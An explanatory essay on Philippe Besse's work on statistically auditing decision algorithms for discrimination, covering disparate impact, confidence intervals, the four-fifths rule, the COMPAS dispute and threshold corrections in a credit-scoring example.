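# Philippe Besse on statistically auditing algorithms for discrimination

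## Who Philippe Besse is and what he asks of a discrimination claim

Philippe Besse is a French statistician who studies how to tell whether automated decision systems disadvantage people because of their sex, origin or age. In 2018 he was professor of statistics at INSA Toulouse, an engineering school, and belonged to the Toulouse Mathematics Institute. In December 2022 he still gave that address, along with OBVIA, an observatory at Université Laval in Quebec that studies the social effects of AI. He earlier worked on functional data, where each observation is a whole curve, such as a climate record over time. The papers listed in MaRDI's *Philippe Besse*, an entry in a German database of mathematical research, are largely on this subject.

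Besse has done most of his work on discrimination with others. He worked on the statistics with Jean-Michel Loubes, Paula Gordaliza, Eustasio del Barrio and Laurent Risser. He and Loubes set out the programme most broadly with the statistician Aurélien Garivier and the law professor Céline Castets-Renard, in *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* ("Can everyday AI be ethical?"; Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2018). The article is limited to everyday systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, insurance, medical care or a job, or that advise judges and police. *Impacts & Risques des Algorithmes d'IA* (Besse, Castets Renard and Loubes, 2020), a set of slides for the French data-protection authority (CNIL), explicitly excludes transhumanism, the singularity and Asimov's laws as science fiction. Besse still held this view in May 2024, when he, a philosopher and a journalist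 complained in a newspaper article, *Intelligence artificielle* (Besnier, Besse and Duquesne), that arguments over when machines will overtake people distract from more insidious dangers, among them systematic bias in hiring, credit and justice.

Accusations of algorithmic discrimination often reach the public through the press. In October 2026 former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of having built recruitment software to keep out women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies it, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026). Testimony like this is a good reason to investigate. If the code contained an instruction to reject women, no statistical analysis would be needed. But often the software is a model that learned from data and contains no such instruction, so the dispute is about how applicants fare as a group. For a claim about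 a group, Besse wants a defined measure, an estimate of it from data, and a controlled risk of being wrong.

He and his co-authors make this demand in several places, usually while criticizing their own profession. In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018), Besse, del Barrio and colleagues object that researchers often use fairness criteria "as a score without statistical control". In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), Besse, del Barrio, Gordaliza, Loubes and Risser find that most studies report a single number "with no estimation of how reliable it is".

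Besse still takes individual cases seriously. In *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?*, the English version of their 2018 article, Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues propose running a model twice on the same files, changing only the recorded sex or origin the second time, and looking for people whose decision changes. There may be only a handful, too few to be statistically significant, but they write that these people were still "clearly discriminated against" and could take the company to court. One proven case therefore shows that one person was wronged, but not how the system treats women or immigrants in general.

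### How a model inherits an inequality

These systems learn from past cases. For example, a bank has files on former borrowers (income, occupation, family situation) and knows which of them repaid. An algorithm searches for the rule that predicts repayment from the files with the fewest errors on average, and the developers then measure its error rate on cases they kept out of the training. Besse and colleagues say the rule finds the past situation most like the present one and predicts accordingly, with no possibility of creativity.

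Three symbols are enough to describe an audit of such a rule. S is the sensitive variable, the characteristic that the law forbids as a basis for decisions, with S = 0 for the protected group and S = 1 for everyone else. Y is the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Ŷ, read "Y hat", is the model's prediction of Y, and Ŷ = 1 leads to the favourable decision.

The "true" value of Y can be a fact about repayment in lending, but in hiring it is often someone's earlier opinion. The CNIL slides describe a model for preselecting candidates from video interviews, trained on transcripts and the verdicts of human recruiters. If those recruiters marked women down, a model that agreed with them perfectly would do the same and still have an error rate of zero.

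The simplest way for an inequality to enter an algorithm is through biased past decisions, because the rule that best fits them is also biased. The algorithm can also widen the inequality, because a classifier has to sort people into two groups. Suppose the typical man's file implies a 60% chance of repayment and the typical woman's 40%. A bank that lends whenever the chance exceeds 50% will accept all the typical men and none of the typical women, which turns a 20-point gap in their chances of repayment into a 100-point gap in their acceptance rates.

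Deleting S from the files does not solve this, because the model can infer S from proxies such as shopping habits, location data and opinions posted on social networks. Bad predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Besse and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher rate because the model overestimates their risk. The higher rate increases the repayments, which makes default more likely.

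A different problem arises when the data include too few members of a group. Most of the large databases that link genetic variants to disease come from people of European ancestry, so risk estimates built on them are probably much less precise for patients of African or Asian ancestry. This can happen even if no past decision-maker treated those patients unfairly.

### What French law forbids

French law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Article 225-1 of the penal code defines the direct kind as any distinction between people based on a listed characteristic. The long list includes origin, sex, age, disability, surname, place of residence and the ability to speak a language other than French. Refusing someone a job, a good or a service because of one of these characteristics carries three years in prison and a fine of €45,000.

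The law of 27 May 2008 adds indirect discrimination. It covers a rule, criterion or practice that looks neutral but is liable to put people with one of those characteristics at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are necessary and appropriate. This definition fits a trained model much better. Besse and colleagues point out that someone alleging individual discrimination also has to show intent, and that an algorithm may discriminate without any.

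The 2008 definition gives no figure or formula for how large a "particular disadvantage" has to be. The 2018 article finds (too) many statistical definitions of discrimination in the literature and no known legal basis for choosing among them. Besse (2022), in *Risques discriminatoires des algorithmes impliqués dans des systèmes d'IA*, calls the law on algorithmic discrimination strict and inapplicable. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to say in advance which models would break the law, but "inapplicable" is too strong if it means that no court could ever apply the 2008 text. The nearest thing to official guidance that Besse cites is a 2012 handbook from the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits, the state's rights ombudsman, which encourages but does not require personnel departments to keep confidential tables of decisions by ethnic origin.

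France instead uses paired testing, known in French as "testing". An investigator answers a job advertisement with two CVs that match in everything relevant, except that one has, say, a name suggesting North African origin, and compares the replies. Lawyers had doubts about the method because evidence obtained by a trick violates the principle that parties must gather proof fairly. In June 2002 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held in a case about the Pym's in Tours that judges could not exclude such evidence for that reason. Under Article 225-3-1 of the penal code, the offence now stands even if the person applied only to expose it. The labour ministry's statistics office, DARES, periodically commissions such tests with thousands of pairs of CVs.

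The software version of this test switches the recorded sex in a model's input files. Besse later found that it detects discrimination poorly, because the proxies for sex in those files stay the same.

### From a table of decisions to three levels of bias

Group measures start from a table that counts decisions.

| | Favourable decision | Unfavourable decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group (S = 0) | a | b | n₁ = a + b |
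| Everyone else (S = 1) | c | d | n₂ = c + d |

The favourable rate is p₁ = a/n₁ in the protected group and p₂ = c/n₂ among the rest. Suppose an employer interviews 30 of 100 women and 100 of 200 men, so the rates are 0.30 and 0.50. The rates differ by 20 points, and their ratio is 0.6. The ratio of the refusal rates, 0.70 to 0.50, is 1.4. Dividing 0.6 by 1.4 gives the odds ratio, about 0.43. All four are standard measures of discrimination computed from the same 300 applications, so a lawyer on either side can choose the one that best supports their case.

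Researchers have proposed dozens of indicators, many of them closely correlated, but in *European Compliance of AI Systems*, Besse (2022) sees a consensus forming around three levels of bias to check first. Each is measured by a ratio that equals 1 when the two groups fare alike. In the formulas, P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B holds.

Disparate impact compares the rates of favourable decisions:

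DI = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

It detects a system that gives the protected group fewer loans, jobs or places, no matter how accurate the system's predictions are. It is 0.6 in the interview example.

The ratio of error rates compares how often the model is wrong:

REC = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 0) / P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 1)

It detects when a system is less reliable for one group, usually because the training data contained too few members of that group. In face recognition, a familiar example, the 2018 article cites error rates of around 30% for women of African descent and 1% for men of European descent.

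Two groups can have equal error rates and still suffer different errors, so the last level splits the mistakes by direction:

RFP = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)

RFN = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = 1)

RFP compares false positive rates and RFN compares false negative rates. Together they show when a system's errors favour one group, such as by giving its members undeserved loans and members of the other group undeserved refusals.

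An auditor can calculate disparate impact from just the decisions and each person's group. The other ratios also require the actual outcome, Y, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. An outside auditor will often be able to calculate disparate impact but have to guess at the other ratios.

The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, shows why Besse wants all three. The news organisation ProPublica called the score racially biased in 2016. A year later, Besse (2017), in *Éthique & Numérique*, presented the evidence for the accusation in a table. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of African Americans had received a high-risk score, against 25% of white people. (A "positive" here is a high-risk score, so a false positive harms the person, the reverse of the lending case.) The vendor,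 Northpointe, answered that the distribution of scores and the overall error rate were similar in both groups. In Besse's account, each side had measured bias at a different level.

Besse and colleagues explain the deadlock with a theorem by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, but they slightly misstate its premise. They say that if Northpointe's two equalities hold and African Americans do reoffend more often, African Americans must have a higher false positive rate. This doesn't follow. Suppose a score flags 45% of each group and is wrong about 35% of each. If half of one group reoffends, 30% of its non-reoffenders are wrongly flagged; if 40% of the other group reoffends, 33% are. The group that reoffends more therefore has a slightly lower false positive rate. Chouldechova's theorem starts from a different equality, that a high score carries the same chance of reoffending in both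 groups, which does conflict with equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. The mistake doesn't weaken the case for checking several levels. Besse's main objection to COMPAS is simply that a tool that is wrong 30 to 40% of the time has little credibility.

### The four-fifths rule

Of the three levels, only disparate impact comes with a well-known legal threshold, and the threshold is American. Besse and colleagues trace its first use to California in 1971. Federal guidelines on employee selection took it up in 1978. Under that text, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. (The English version of the 2018 article says "above 0.8" where the French has below; the French is correct.)

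If the ratio is low, the employer must explain why. If it proves that its criteria are necessary to its economic interests, discrimination is not established. The French law of 2008 leaves room for a similar defence, based on a legitimate aim and necessary means, but sets no numerical threshold below which an employer should prepare one.

The 1978 text of the rule, reproduced in the CNIL slides, allows exceptions to the 0.8 cut-off, though people tend to quote the cut-off without them. A gap smaller than one-fifth may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the differences "are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant". The rule itself therefore already provides a basis for Besse's request for a margin of error.

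As an example of what the margin does, the same slides report a disparate impact of 0.74 for the DARES paired tests in hiring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83. Equal treatment, a ratio of 1, lies well outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the range includes 0.8, the threshold in the American test, so the data are not enough to tell whether French recruiters failed that test, even though 0.74 is below the threshold.

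## Estimating disparate impact with a confidence interval

To put a margin of error on a disparate impact, an auditor has to know how far a ratio computed from a sample is likely to be from the true one. Besse, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes derived a formula for this in their 2018 paper. The formula uses only the table of decisions by group, so the auditor does not have to inspect the model.

Besse and his coauthors treat the n people in the data as independent random draws from a larger population, such as everyone who might apply. The true disparate impact (DI) is a ratio for that whole population, and the estimate, T, is the same ratio computed in the sample.

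### The derivation

Each person in the data contributes four values, each of them 1 or 0 depending on whether a description fits that person. Averaging over the sample gives four proportions:

- x₁, the share of the sample who belong to the protected group and received the favourable decision
- x₂, the share who belong to the other group and received it
- x₃, the share who belong to the protected group
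- x₄, the share who belong to the other group

The favourable rates are x₁/x₃ and x₂/x₄, so

T = (x₁ · x₄) / (x₂ · x₃)

By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values follow an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution around their true values, with a spread inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The four averages are correlated, because a sample that happens to contain more women will usually contain more successful women. Besse and colleagues therefore describe the spread with a 4 × 4 matrix, Σ, which holds the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair.

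The theorem covers averages, but T is a ratio of products of averages, so Besse and colleagues use the delta method to extend the result to T. In a large sample, the four averages are close to their true values, and the method approximates T near those values by a linear function whose slopes are the partial derivatives of T. Since a weighted sum of these normal variables is also normal, T is approximately normal. If ∇ is the column of four slopes, the standard error of T is σ/√n, where σ² = ∇ᵀΣ∇. The 95% confidence interval is T ± 1.96 × σ/√n.

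For disparate impact the matrix algebra reduces to something that an auditor can do on a calculator:

standard error = DI × √[(1 − r₀)/(n₀r₀) + (1 − r₁)/(n₁r₁)]

Here r₀ is the favourable rate in the protected group and n₀ is the size of that group, while r₁ and n₁ are the same quantities for the other group. The product n₀r₀ is the number of people in the protected group who got the favourable decision. When few people succeed, this number affects the precision of the ratio much more than the number of applicants does, so a firm that received 10,000 applications and hired twelve people has a very imprecise ratio.

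### An example with 1,000 applicants, then 10,000

Suppose an employer accepts 100 of 400 women and 200 of 600 men. The acceptance rates are 0.25 and 0.333, so DI is 0.75. The two terms under the root are 0.0075 and 0.0033, and the standard error is 0.078. The 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90.

As with the DARES paired tests, the interval excludes 1 but includes 0.8. The employer's rates are therefore unequal, but nobody has shown that they breach the four-fifths rule, since the data are compatible with a true ratio of 0.85 as well as one of 0.65.

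If the employer instead accepts 1,000 of 4,000 women and 2,000 of 6,000 men, the acceptance rates and their ratio stay the same, but the standard error falls to 0.025 and the interval narrows to between 0.702 and 0.798. This counts as a breach because the upper end of the interval is now just below the 0.8 threshold.

The two verdicts differ because 0.75 is five times as far from 1 as from 0.8, and detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many applicants. At these rates, about 375 applicants are enough to rule out equality, but it takes about 9,400 to rule out 0.8.

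The disagreement can also go the other way, since in a huge sample a ratio of 0.97 can be significantly different from 1 but nowhere near a breach of 0.8. Raghavan and Kim, a computer scientist and a law professor, warn in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that with enough data a significance test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action. An interval is more useful here than a significance result alone because it also gives the size of the gap.

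### Results on three public datasets

Besse and colleagues applied the formula to three datasets that fairness researchers often use.

| Data | Sensitive variable | DI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, income above $50,000 | Gender | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Adult census, income above $50,000 | Origin | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| German credit | Origin | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| COMPAS data, actual reoffending | Ethnic origin | 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.81 |
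| COMPAS score | Ethnic origin | 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.74 |

The Adult data come from a 1994 US census. The "favourable decision" is an income above $50,000, so these two ratios describe an inequality among people, not the behaviour of any algorithm. Models trained on the data mostly make the gender gap worse. With almost 30,000 records, the interval for gender is narrow, and even its upper end is less than half of 0.8. Besse and colleagues note that the gap could come from how the sample was selected as well as from the population.

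Two years later, Besse and his co-authors checked the formula in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* with a bootstrap, which estimates the spread of a statistic by resampling the data rather than from theory. They made 1,000 resampled versions of the Adult data and computed the gender ratio in each. The formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and the bootstrap gave 0.349 to 0.385. They prefer the formula because it takes far less computation. Elsewhere in the article, they report 0.343 to 0.377 for what appears to be the same ratio, without explaining the difference.

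The agreement suggests that the algebra is correct, but it is to be expected with so many records. The article also says that the method, unlike an earlier one, "does not rely on Gaussian approximation". That is wrong, because the method relies on the central limit theorem, which provides a Gaussian approximation that could fail in a small sample.

### Who has to prove what

Besse and colleagues use the German credit figure as their main illustration of why an interval matters. The estimate of 0.77 alone would indicate a breach of the four-fifths rule, but the interval extends to 0.87, so they conclude that discrimination by the bank "can not be shown".

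This is correct, but the formal test in the same paper reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis, the claim kept unless there is strong enough evidence against it, is that DI is at or below the threshold. A system passes only if its estimate exceeds 0.8 by at least 1.645 standard errors, so a system that should fail has at most a 5% chance of passing. (The paper garbles the final rejection rule, but this one follows from its derivation.) The German bank does not pass, because its estimate is not above 0.8.

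The data therefore don't establish whether the bank complied with the rule. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.048. With that precision, the bank would need an estimate of about 0.88 to prove compliance, and an accuser would need about 0.72 to prove a breach. If the estimate falls between those values, the side with the burden of proof loses. Besse and colleagues put that burden on one side in the theorem and on the other in the example, and do not comment on the switch.

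Either rule can be reasonable. In American employment cases, as Raghavan and Kim explain, the person complaining has to produce evidence of a disparity before the employer has to justify anything. Besse and colleagues' reading of the German data fits that rule. A regulator deciding whether to let a product onto the market could sensibly demand the reverse. But a finding of "no significant discrimination" is close to useless unless the auditor states which rule was used, because a small enough sample will lead to that finding for almost any system.

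### COMPAS

The COMPAS data cover 7,214 offenders over two years, divided into white and non-white. The interval for the score, 0.68 to 0.74, lies entirely below 0.8, so the breach is clear, unlike in the German data. Oddly, Besse and colleagues write that "the level of discrimination is low" and move on to error rates. It is low compared with the gender gap in the Adult data, but not by the threshold they apply everywhere else.

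Error rates were also at the centre of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, sets out the algebra behind Chouldechova's proof that such criteria conflict, though with the size of each group where its reoffending rate should be. The correct version is

PPV = (TPR · b) / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b))

where PPV is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, TPR is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, and b is the share of the group who reoffend. Suppose that TPR is 60% and FPR is 30% in both groups. If half of one group reoffends, 67% of its flagged members will do so. If 40% of the other group reoffends, the figure is 57%. The error rates are equal, but a high score is a worse sign in one group than in the other. To give the score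 the same meaning in both, the vendor would have to let the error rates diverge.

A larger sample would have given each side a more precise estimate of its preferred measure, but it would not have settled their argument over which measure to use. It also would not have answered Besse's more basic objection that the score is wrong too often to be credible.

### Small groups

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms. One hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At both firms, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67, but at the small firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have reversed the result.

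The 2018 formula works poorly on these numbers. For the small firm it gives an interval from −0.37 to 1.71, but a ratio of two rates cannot be negative. For the larger firm it gives 0.34 to 0.996, which just excludes equality, while a chi-squared test on the same 200 people gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The problem is the formula's symmetric interval. A ratio cannot fall below 0 but can rise without limit, so its distribution in small samples has a long upper tail.

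The formal test performs even worse. If the small firm had hired all ten women and three of the ten men, its test statistic would be 1.57, short of the required 1.645, so the firm would have failed to prove that it does not disadvantage women.

A standard remedy is to compute the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then convert back. This gives 0.41 to 1.09 for the larger firm and 0.14 to 3.17 for the small one. Courts in the United States also use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't depend on a large sample. Neither method adds information, and for a firm with twenty applicants, the decisions alone cannot settle the question.

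### Unrepresentative samples

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the auditor's data come from the wrong population, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the bias in the estimate.

This matters most when a developer tests a model before selling it and has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a hiring model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Matching the data to the population by sex and race is not enough if education or work history still differ. A developer can also cheat by adding well-qualified women to the test data until the ratio looks acceptable. If an accuser must show statistical significance, the developer can test on fewer people. A regulator can't easily prevent this by keeping one shared dataset, because each model needs its own inputs, such as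 video interviews for a model that scores them.

An audit of real decisions avoids most of this because it uses the actual applicants, but who applied can still distort the result. An employer that discourages women from applying may get a few very strong female candidates and a favorable ratio, while one that recruits women widely may get a worse ratio.

### Many groups, many tests

French law lists many protected characteristics, and some of them, such as origin, have many categories. For these cases Besse and colleagues suggest performing several tests but propose no correction for multiple testing. If an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a system that treats everyone equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Checking three measures of bias for each group raises that chance further.

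The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% among the tests. With ten tests, each interval becomes about 43% wider. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.97 and still exclude equality. Wider intervals make real discrimination against a small group harder to detect.

How much this matters depends on the burden of proof. If certification requires evidence that the ratio is above 0.8 for every group, the system must pass all ten tests, and the risk of wrongly certifying it stays at 5% or less without a correction for multiple testing. But a fair system could then fail one of the tests by chance.

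### Comparing two intervals

Auditors often want to know whether one ratio differs from another, for example before and after a change to a model. Two ratios can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict a test. Two independent estimates of 0.70 and 0.82, each with a standard error of 0.04, have overlapping intervals of 0.62 to 0.78 and 0.74 to 0.90. But their difference of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.057, so it is significant at the 5% level.

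Besse and colleagues compare the intervals for models with and without gender or origin, and report no significant change. They may well be right, as the estimates barely change, but testing this requires an interval for the difference. The COMPAS result is less clear. The ratio is 0.76 for actual reoffending and 0.71 for the score, and the intervals overlap slightly. If the two estimates were independent, they would be about 1.8 standard errors apart. Because they come from the same 7,214 people, the difference is probably more precise than that. A bootstrap that recomputed both ratios on each resample would show whether the score widened the existing gap.

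### Objections to the 0.8 threshold

The interval shows how precisely an auditor knows the ratio, but someone else has to decide what ratio is unacceptably low. Charpentier presents the method as an alternative to the fixed threshold, in which the data determine the tolerance. But comparing the interval with 1 only tests for equality, and with enough data almost any system would fail that test. Besse and his co-authors mostly return to the fixed threshold of 0.8, which they call a legal score.

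Raghavan and Kim reply that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal rule, even in the United States. In the 1978 guidelines it was a rule of thumb to help agencies choose which cases to pursue, and the Supreme Court noted in 1988 that courts, too, had used it only as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Judges look at both the size of the gap and its statistical significance. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that AI researchers use this one number in place of a whole body of law.

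The threshold can also fail an employer with a small gap in hiring rates and pass one with a much larger gap. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. One that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, though its gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. By the 2018 formula, ruling out equal hiring rates takes about 4,000 applicants in each group at the first employer and about 35 in each group at the second.

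A developer who knows the disparate impact threshold can adjust a model to meet it. Most models produce a score, and the selection rates depend on where the user sets the cut-off. A developer can pick a cut-off at which the ratio passes while the ranking still favours one group, which matters if recruiters then interview from the top of the list. A worthless model that selects people at random also passes.

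Raghavan and Kim still defend comparing selection rates as a first screen in court. The comparison doesn't require outcome data, so missing or biased outcomes cannot distort it. This is a good argument for computing disparate impact and its confidence interval, but not for treating 0.8 as the line between lawful and unlawful.

The American government is now abandoning the guidelines that the 0.8 threshold comes from. The Justice Department concluded in an opinion of June 9, 2026 that they are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to rescind them, though National Law Review notes that its agenda is a statement of intent, not a change in the law. Disparate impact itself is written into the Civil Rights Act,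 which these steps do not amend. They also do not affect the calculation, since an auditor can compare the same interval with 0.8, 0.9 or any other threshold a French court or legislature might one day choose.

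## Testing and correcting a credit-scoring model, and the cost in accuracy

A confidence interval shows how unequal a model's decisions are, but not where the inequality comes from or how to reduce it. Besse studied both questions in his 2022 article, using a stand-in for a bank's credit score. He used the Adult census data, which covered about 45,000 people after cleaning. Each record includes a person's age, job, education, marital status and weekly working hours. A prediction that the person earned more than $50,000 counts as an approved loan.

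Besse split the records at random. He trained the models on 29,000, used 8,000 to choose settings such as the size of a decision tree, and kept about 8,000 for the final measurements, because a model tends to look better on cases it has already learned from.

In the data, 11.6% of women and 31.5% of men had a high income, which gives a disparate impact of 0.37. The women worked fewer hours and held jobs with less responsibility, although their education was similar. They were also more likely to have children and no partner. Besse wonders whether the census takers mainly questioned heads of households.

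His first model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. Its disparate impact was 0.25, and its interval did not overlap the one for the data, so the model had widened the gap. In 2020, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* had reported the same for four types of model trained on these data. Besse and his co-authors also ruled out the explanation that women make up only a third of the records. When they retrained three of the models on equal numbers of men and women, the results hardly changed.

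### Deleting gender and switching it

Besse then retrained the regression without gender, and the disparate impact rose only from 0.25 to 0.27. He also ran a paired test on the model, switching only the recorded gender. This gave a ratio of 0.90, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

Both results follow from the way the regression builds its score. If c is the number of points a file gains when it says "male", b is the list of weights on the other characteristics, and X̄ is a group's average on those characteristics, then

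average gap in score = c + b · (X̄ for men − X̄ for women)

The second term contains the proxies, such as hours and occupation. A paired test changes c but not the second term, while disparate impact reflects both. Deleting gender removes c, but retraining then adjusts the weights in b, so the proxies can reproduce some of c's effect.

A model with c = 0 passes every paired test, however large the second term is. Suppose a lender approves anyone who works at least 40 hours a week, and 60% of men and 30% of women do. The disparate impact is 0.5, yet switching the gender on a file never changes a decision.

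Some proxies are almost copies of the sensitive variable. The original Adult file has a family relationship column whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". Besse and his co-authors removed that column for the 2020 survey, but also deleting gender still barely changed disparate impact or accuracy.

The survey also describes how a developer can easily cheat on paired tests by running each file through the model as a man and as a woman and keeping the better answer. The resulting system passes every paired test by construction, but in the survey's experiments its disparate impact barely changed.

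Besse (2021), in *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA*, concludes from a credit-score example that auditing a learning algorithm after the fact is difficult or even impossible. This conclusion is too strong. The paired test failed, but calculating the figure of 0.25 required only the model's decisions and the applicants' gender, so an outsider with a realistic set of applications could have done it without seeing how the model worked.

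### Individual and group evidence

The natural reading of 0.90 is that marking the same files "female" instead of "male" cuts approvals by about 10%. Under the standard in the 2018 article by Besse and colleagues, even a handful of changed decisions counts as discrimination, so the test did detect discrimination against the applicants behind that 10%, although Besse writes in 2022 that it no longer detects any.

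If changing only a woman's recorded sex in a paired test turns a refusal into an approval, the model used her sex against her, which is evidence of direct discrimination. A low disparate impact shows that women fare worse as a group, whatever the cause, and can open a case of indirect discrimination. A ratio of 0.25 doesn't show that a particular woman who was refused a loan would have got it as a man. A bank whose model passes a thousand paired tests may still lend to women and men at different rates.

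The 2020 survey suggests building better pairs by matching a woman with her closest male counterpart, whose hours, job and other gender-dependent characteristics are shifted too, instead of changing only the gender in her file. Researchers construct such pairs with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another with the least total change. But the tester must decide which characteristics to shift. If long hours are a good reason to lend, a test that shifts them will treat a legitimate criterion as discrimination.

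In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor ACPR, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) see a similar difficulty in any rule that similar people should get similar treatment. Someone has to define "similar", which is especially hard when the definition involves sensitive characteristics. They therefore concentrate on group measures.

### Accuracy, bias and explanation

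Besse's most accurate model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 86% of the time, against 84% for the logistic regression. A model that refused everyone would be right about 75% of the time, because only about a quarter of the people had a high income. The forest's disparate impact was 0.36, almost the same as in the data.

So the forest was both more accurate and less biased than the regression, but its decisions were harder to explain. A bank can read a regression's weights and tell a customer which ones counted against them. It can't do this with a forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of trees. Besse points out that this matters for a firm that has to defend a low ratio under the four-fifths rule.

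A single decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can be easy to follow if it is small. Besse's full tree had around a hundred end points and was more accurate than the regression. When he pruned it to around ten so that people could read it, its accuracy fell to about the regression's level. The pruned tree made the gender gap only slightly worse than it was in the data.

Complicated models are not generally safe. In the 2020 survey, the most accurate model was gradient boosting, which also combines many trees, and it still widened the gender gap.

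### Who benefits from the errors

Besse next looked at the pruned tree's mistakes. Its false positive rate was 0.081 for men and 0.016 for women. Its false negative rate was 0.38 for men and 0.41 for women. Together with the share of high earners in each group, these rates imply that the tree was wrong about 17% of the men and 6% of the women. (Besse prints 7.9% for women, but his ratio of 0.36 between the two error rates fits 6%.)

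A man with a low income was five times as likely as a woman with a low income to get a loan by mistake, but an auditor who checked only the overall error rates would think the tree served women better. The difference in false negatives was three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The test sample contained only about 300 women with high incomes, so that difference is about one standard error.

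Besse concludes that the bank takes more risks for the benefit of men, even though it predicts men less well. This is true of the totals, but the bank requires the same estimated chance of at least 50% from men and women. Women have lower scores on average, so fewer of those with low incomes reach 50% and are approved by mistake.

### A lower threshold for women

To correct the imbalance, Besse trained one model for men and another for women. He kept the threshold at 0.5 for men and lowered it for women, to 0.3 for the forest and 0.2 for the pruned tree. He chose the lower thresholds using the validation sample to make the false positive rates similar, then applied them to the test sample.

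The lower threshold probably accounted for most of the correction. In the 2020 survey, using separate models alone brought the disparate impact only slightly closer to its level in the data, whereas changing the threshold alone could bring it to 0.8.

Besse reports that the correction reduced all three levels of bias. The false positive rates became similar, the error rates moved closer together, and the disparate impact improved. The table below gives a rough illustration by applying his figures for the original tree to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, then raising the women's false positive rate to the men's. Raising that rate does not determine how many more high-earning women get loans, so the last column gives a range from none to all of them.

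| | Men | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 315 | 116 | 116 |
| High earners approved | 195 | 68 | 68 to 116 |
| Low earners approved | 55 | 14 | 72 |
| Share of approvals that are mistakes | 22% | 17% | 38% to 51% |
| Disparate impact | | 0.33 | 0.56 to 0.75 |

Even in the best case, the disparate impact stays below 0.8, so a lender that equalised false positives in this way would still fail the four-fifths rule. The error rates become more equal, but only because the model gets worse for women. It made 62 mistakes per 1,000 women before the correction and would make at least 72 after it.

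The new thresholds also imply something about costs. A lender gains from approving an applicant if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, or p > loss / (gain + loss)

where p is the chance of repayment. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a default costs as much as a good loan earns. A threshold of 0.2 makes sense if it costs only a quarter as much. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a bank that uses 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women is treating a woman's default as much cheaper than a man's.

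Besse accepts that the correction would make the bank's predictions worse and its lending riskier. But he says the bank could then explain its decisions to customers and would have solid arguments for an "ethical" image. He prefers the pruned tree with the lower threshold, though he describes the exercise as a search for "the least bad compromise". Privacy, accuracy, explanation and fairness conflict, and he doesn't think a single formula can balance them. The choice is partly economic, legal and political, so he wants developers to document it.

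He also says the correction helps women without harming men. That holds only if the bank can afford to lend to everyone it approves.

### The over-indebtedness objection

In a 2021 article in The Conversation, Goglin argued for correcting differences in error rates but leaving the underlying income inequality alone. According to Besse, Goglin's reason was that correcting the inequality would push women into excessive debt. Besse calls this position somewhat paternalistic and says it overlooks who benefits from the false positives.

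The table partly supports each of them. Before the correction, 17% of the women with loans were low earners, compared with 22% of the men, so the bank could have approved more women before their share of low earners reached the men's. But equalising the false positive rates raises the women's share to at least 38%. Besse's argument justifies a somewhat lower threshold for women, but not one as low as 0.2.

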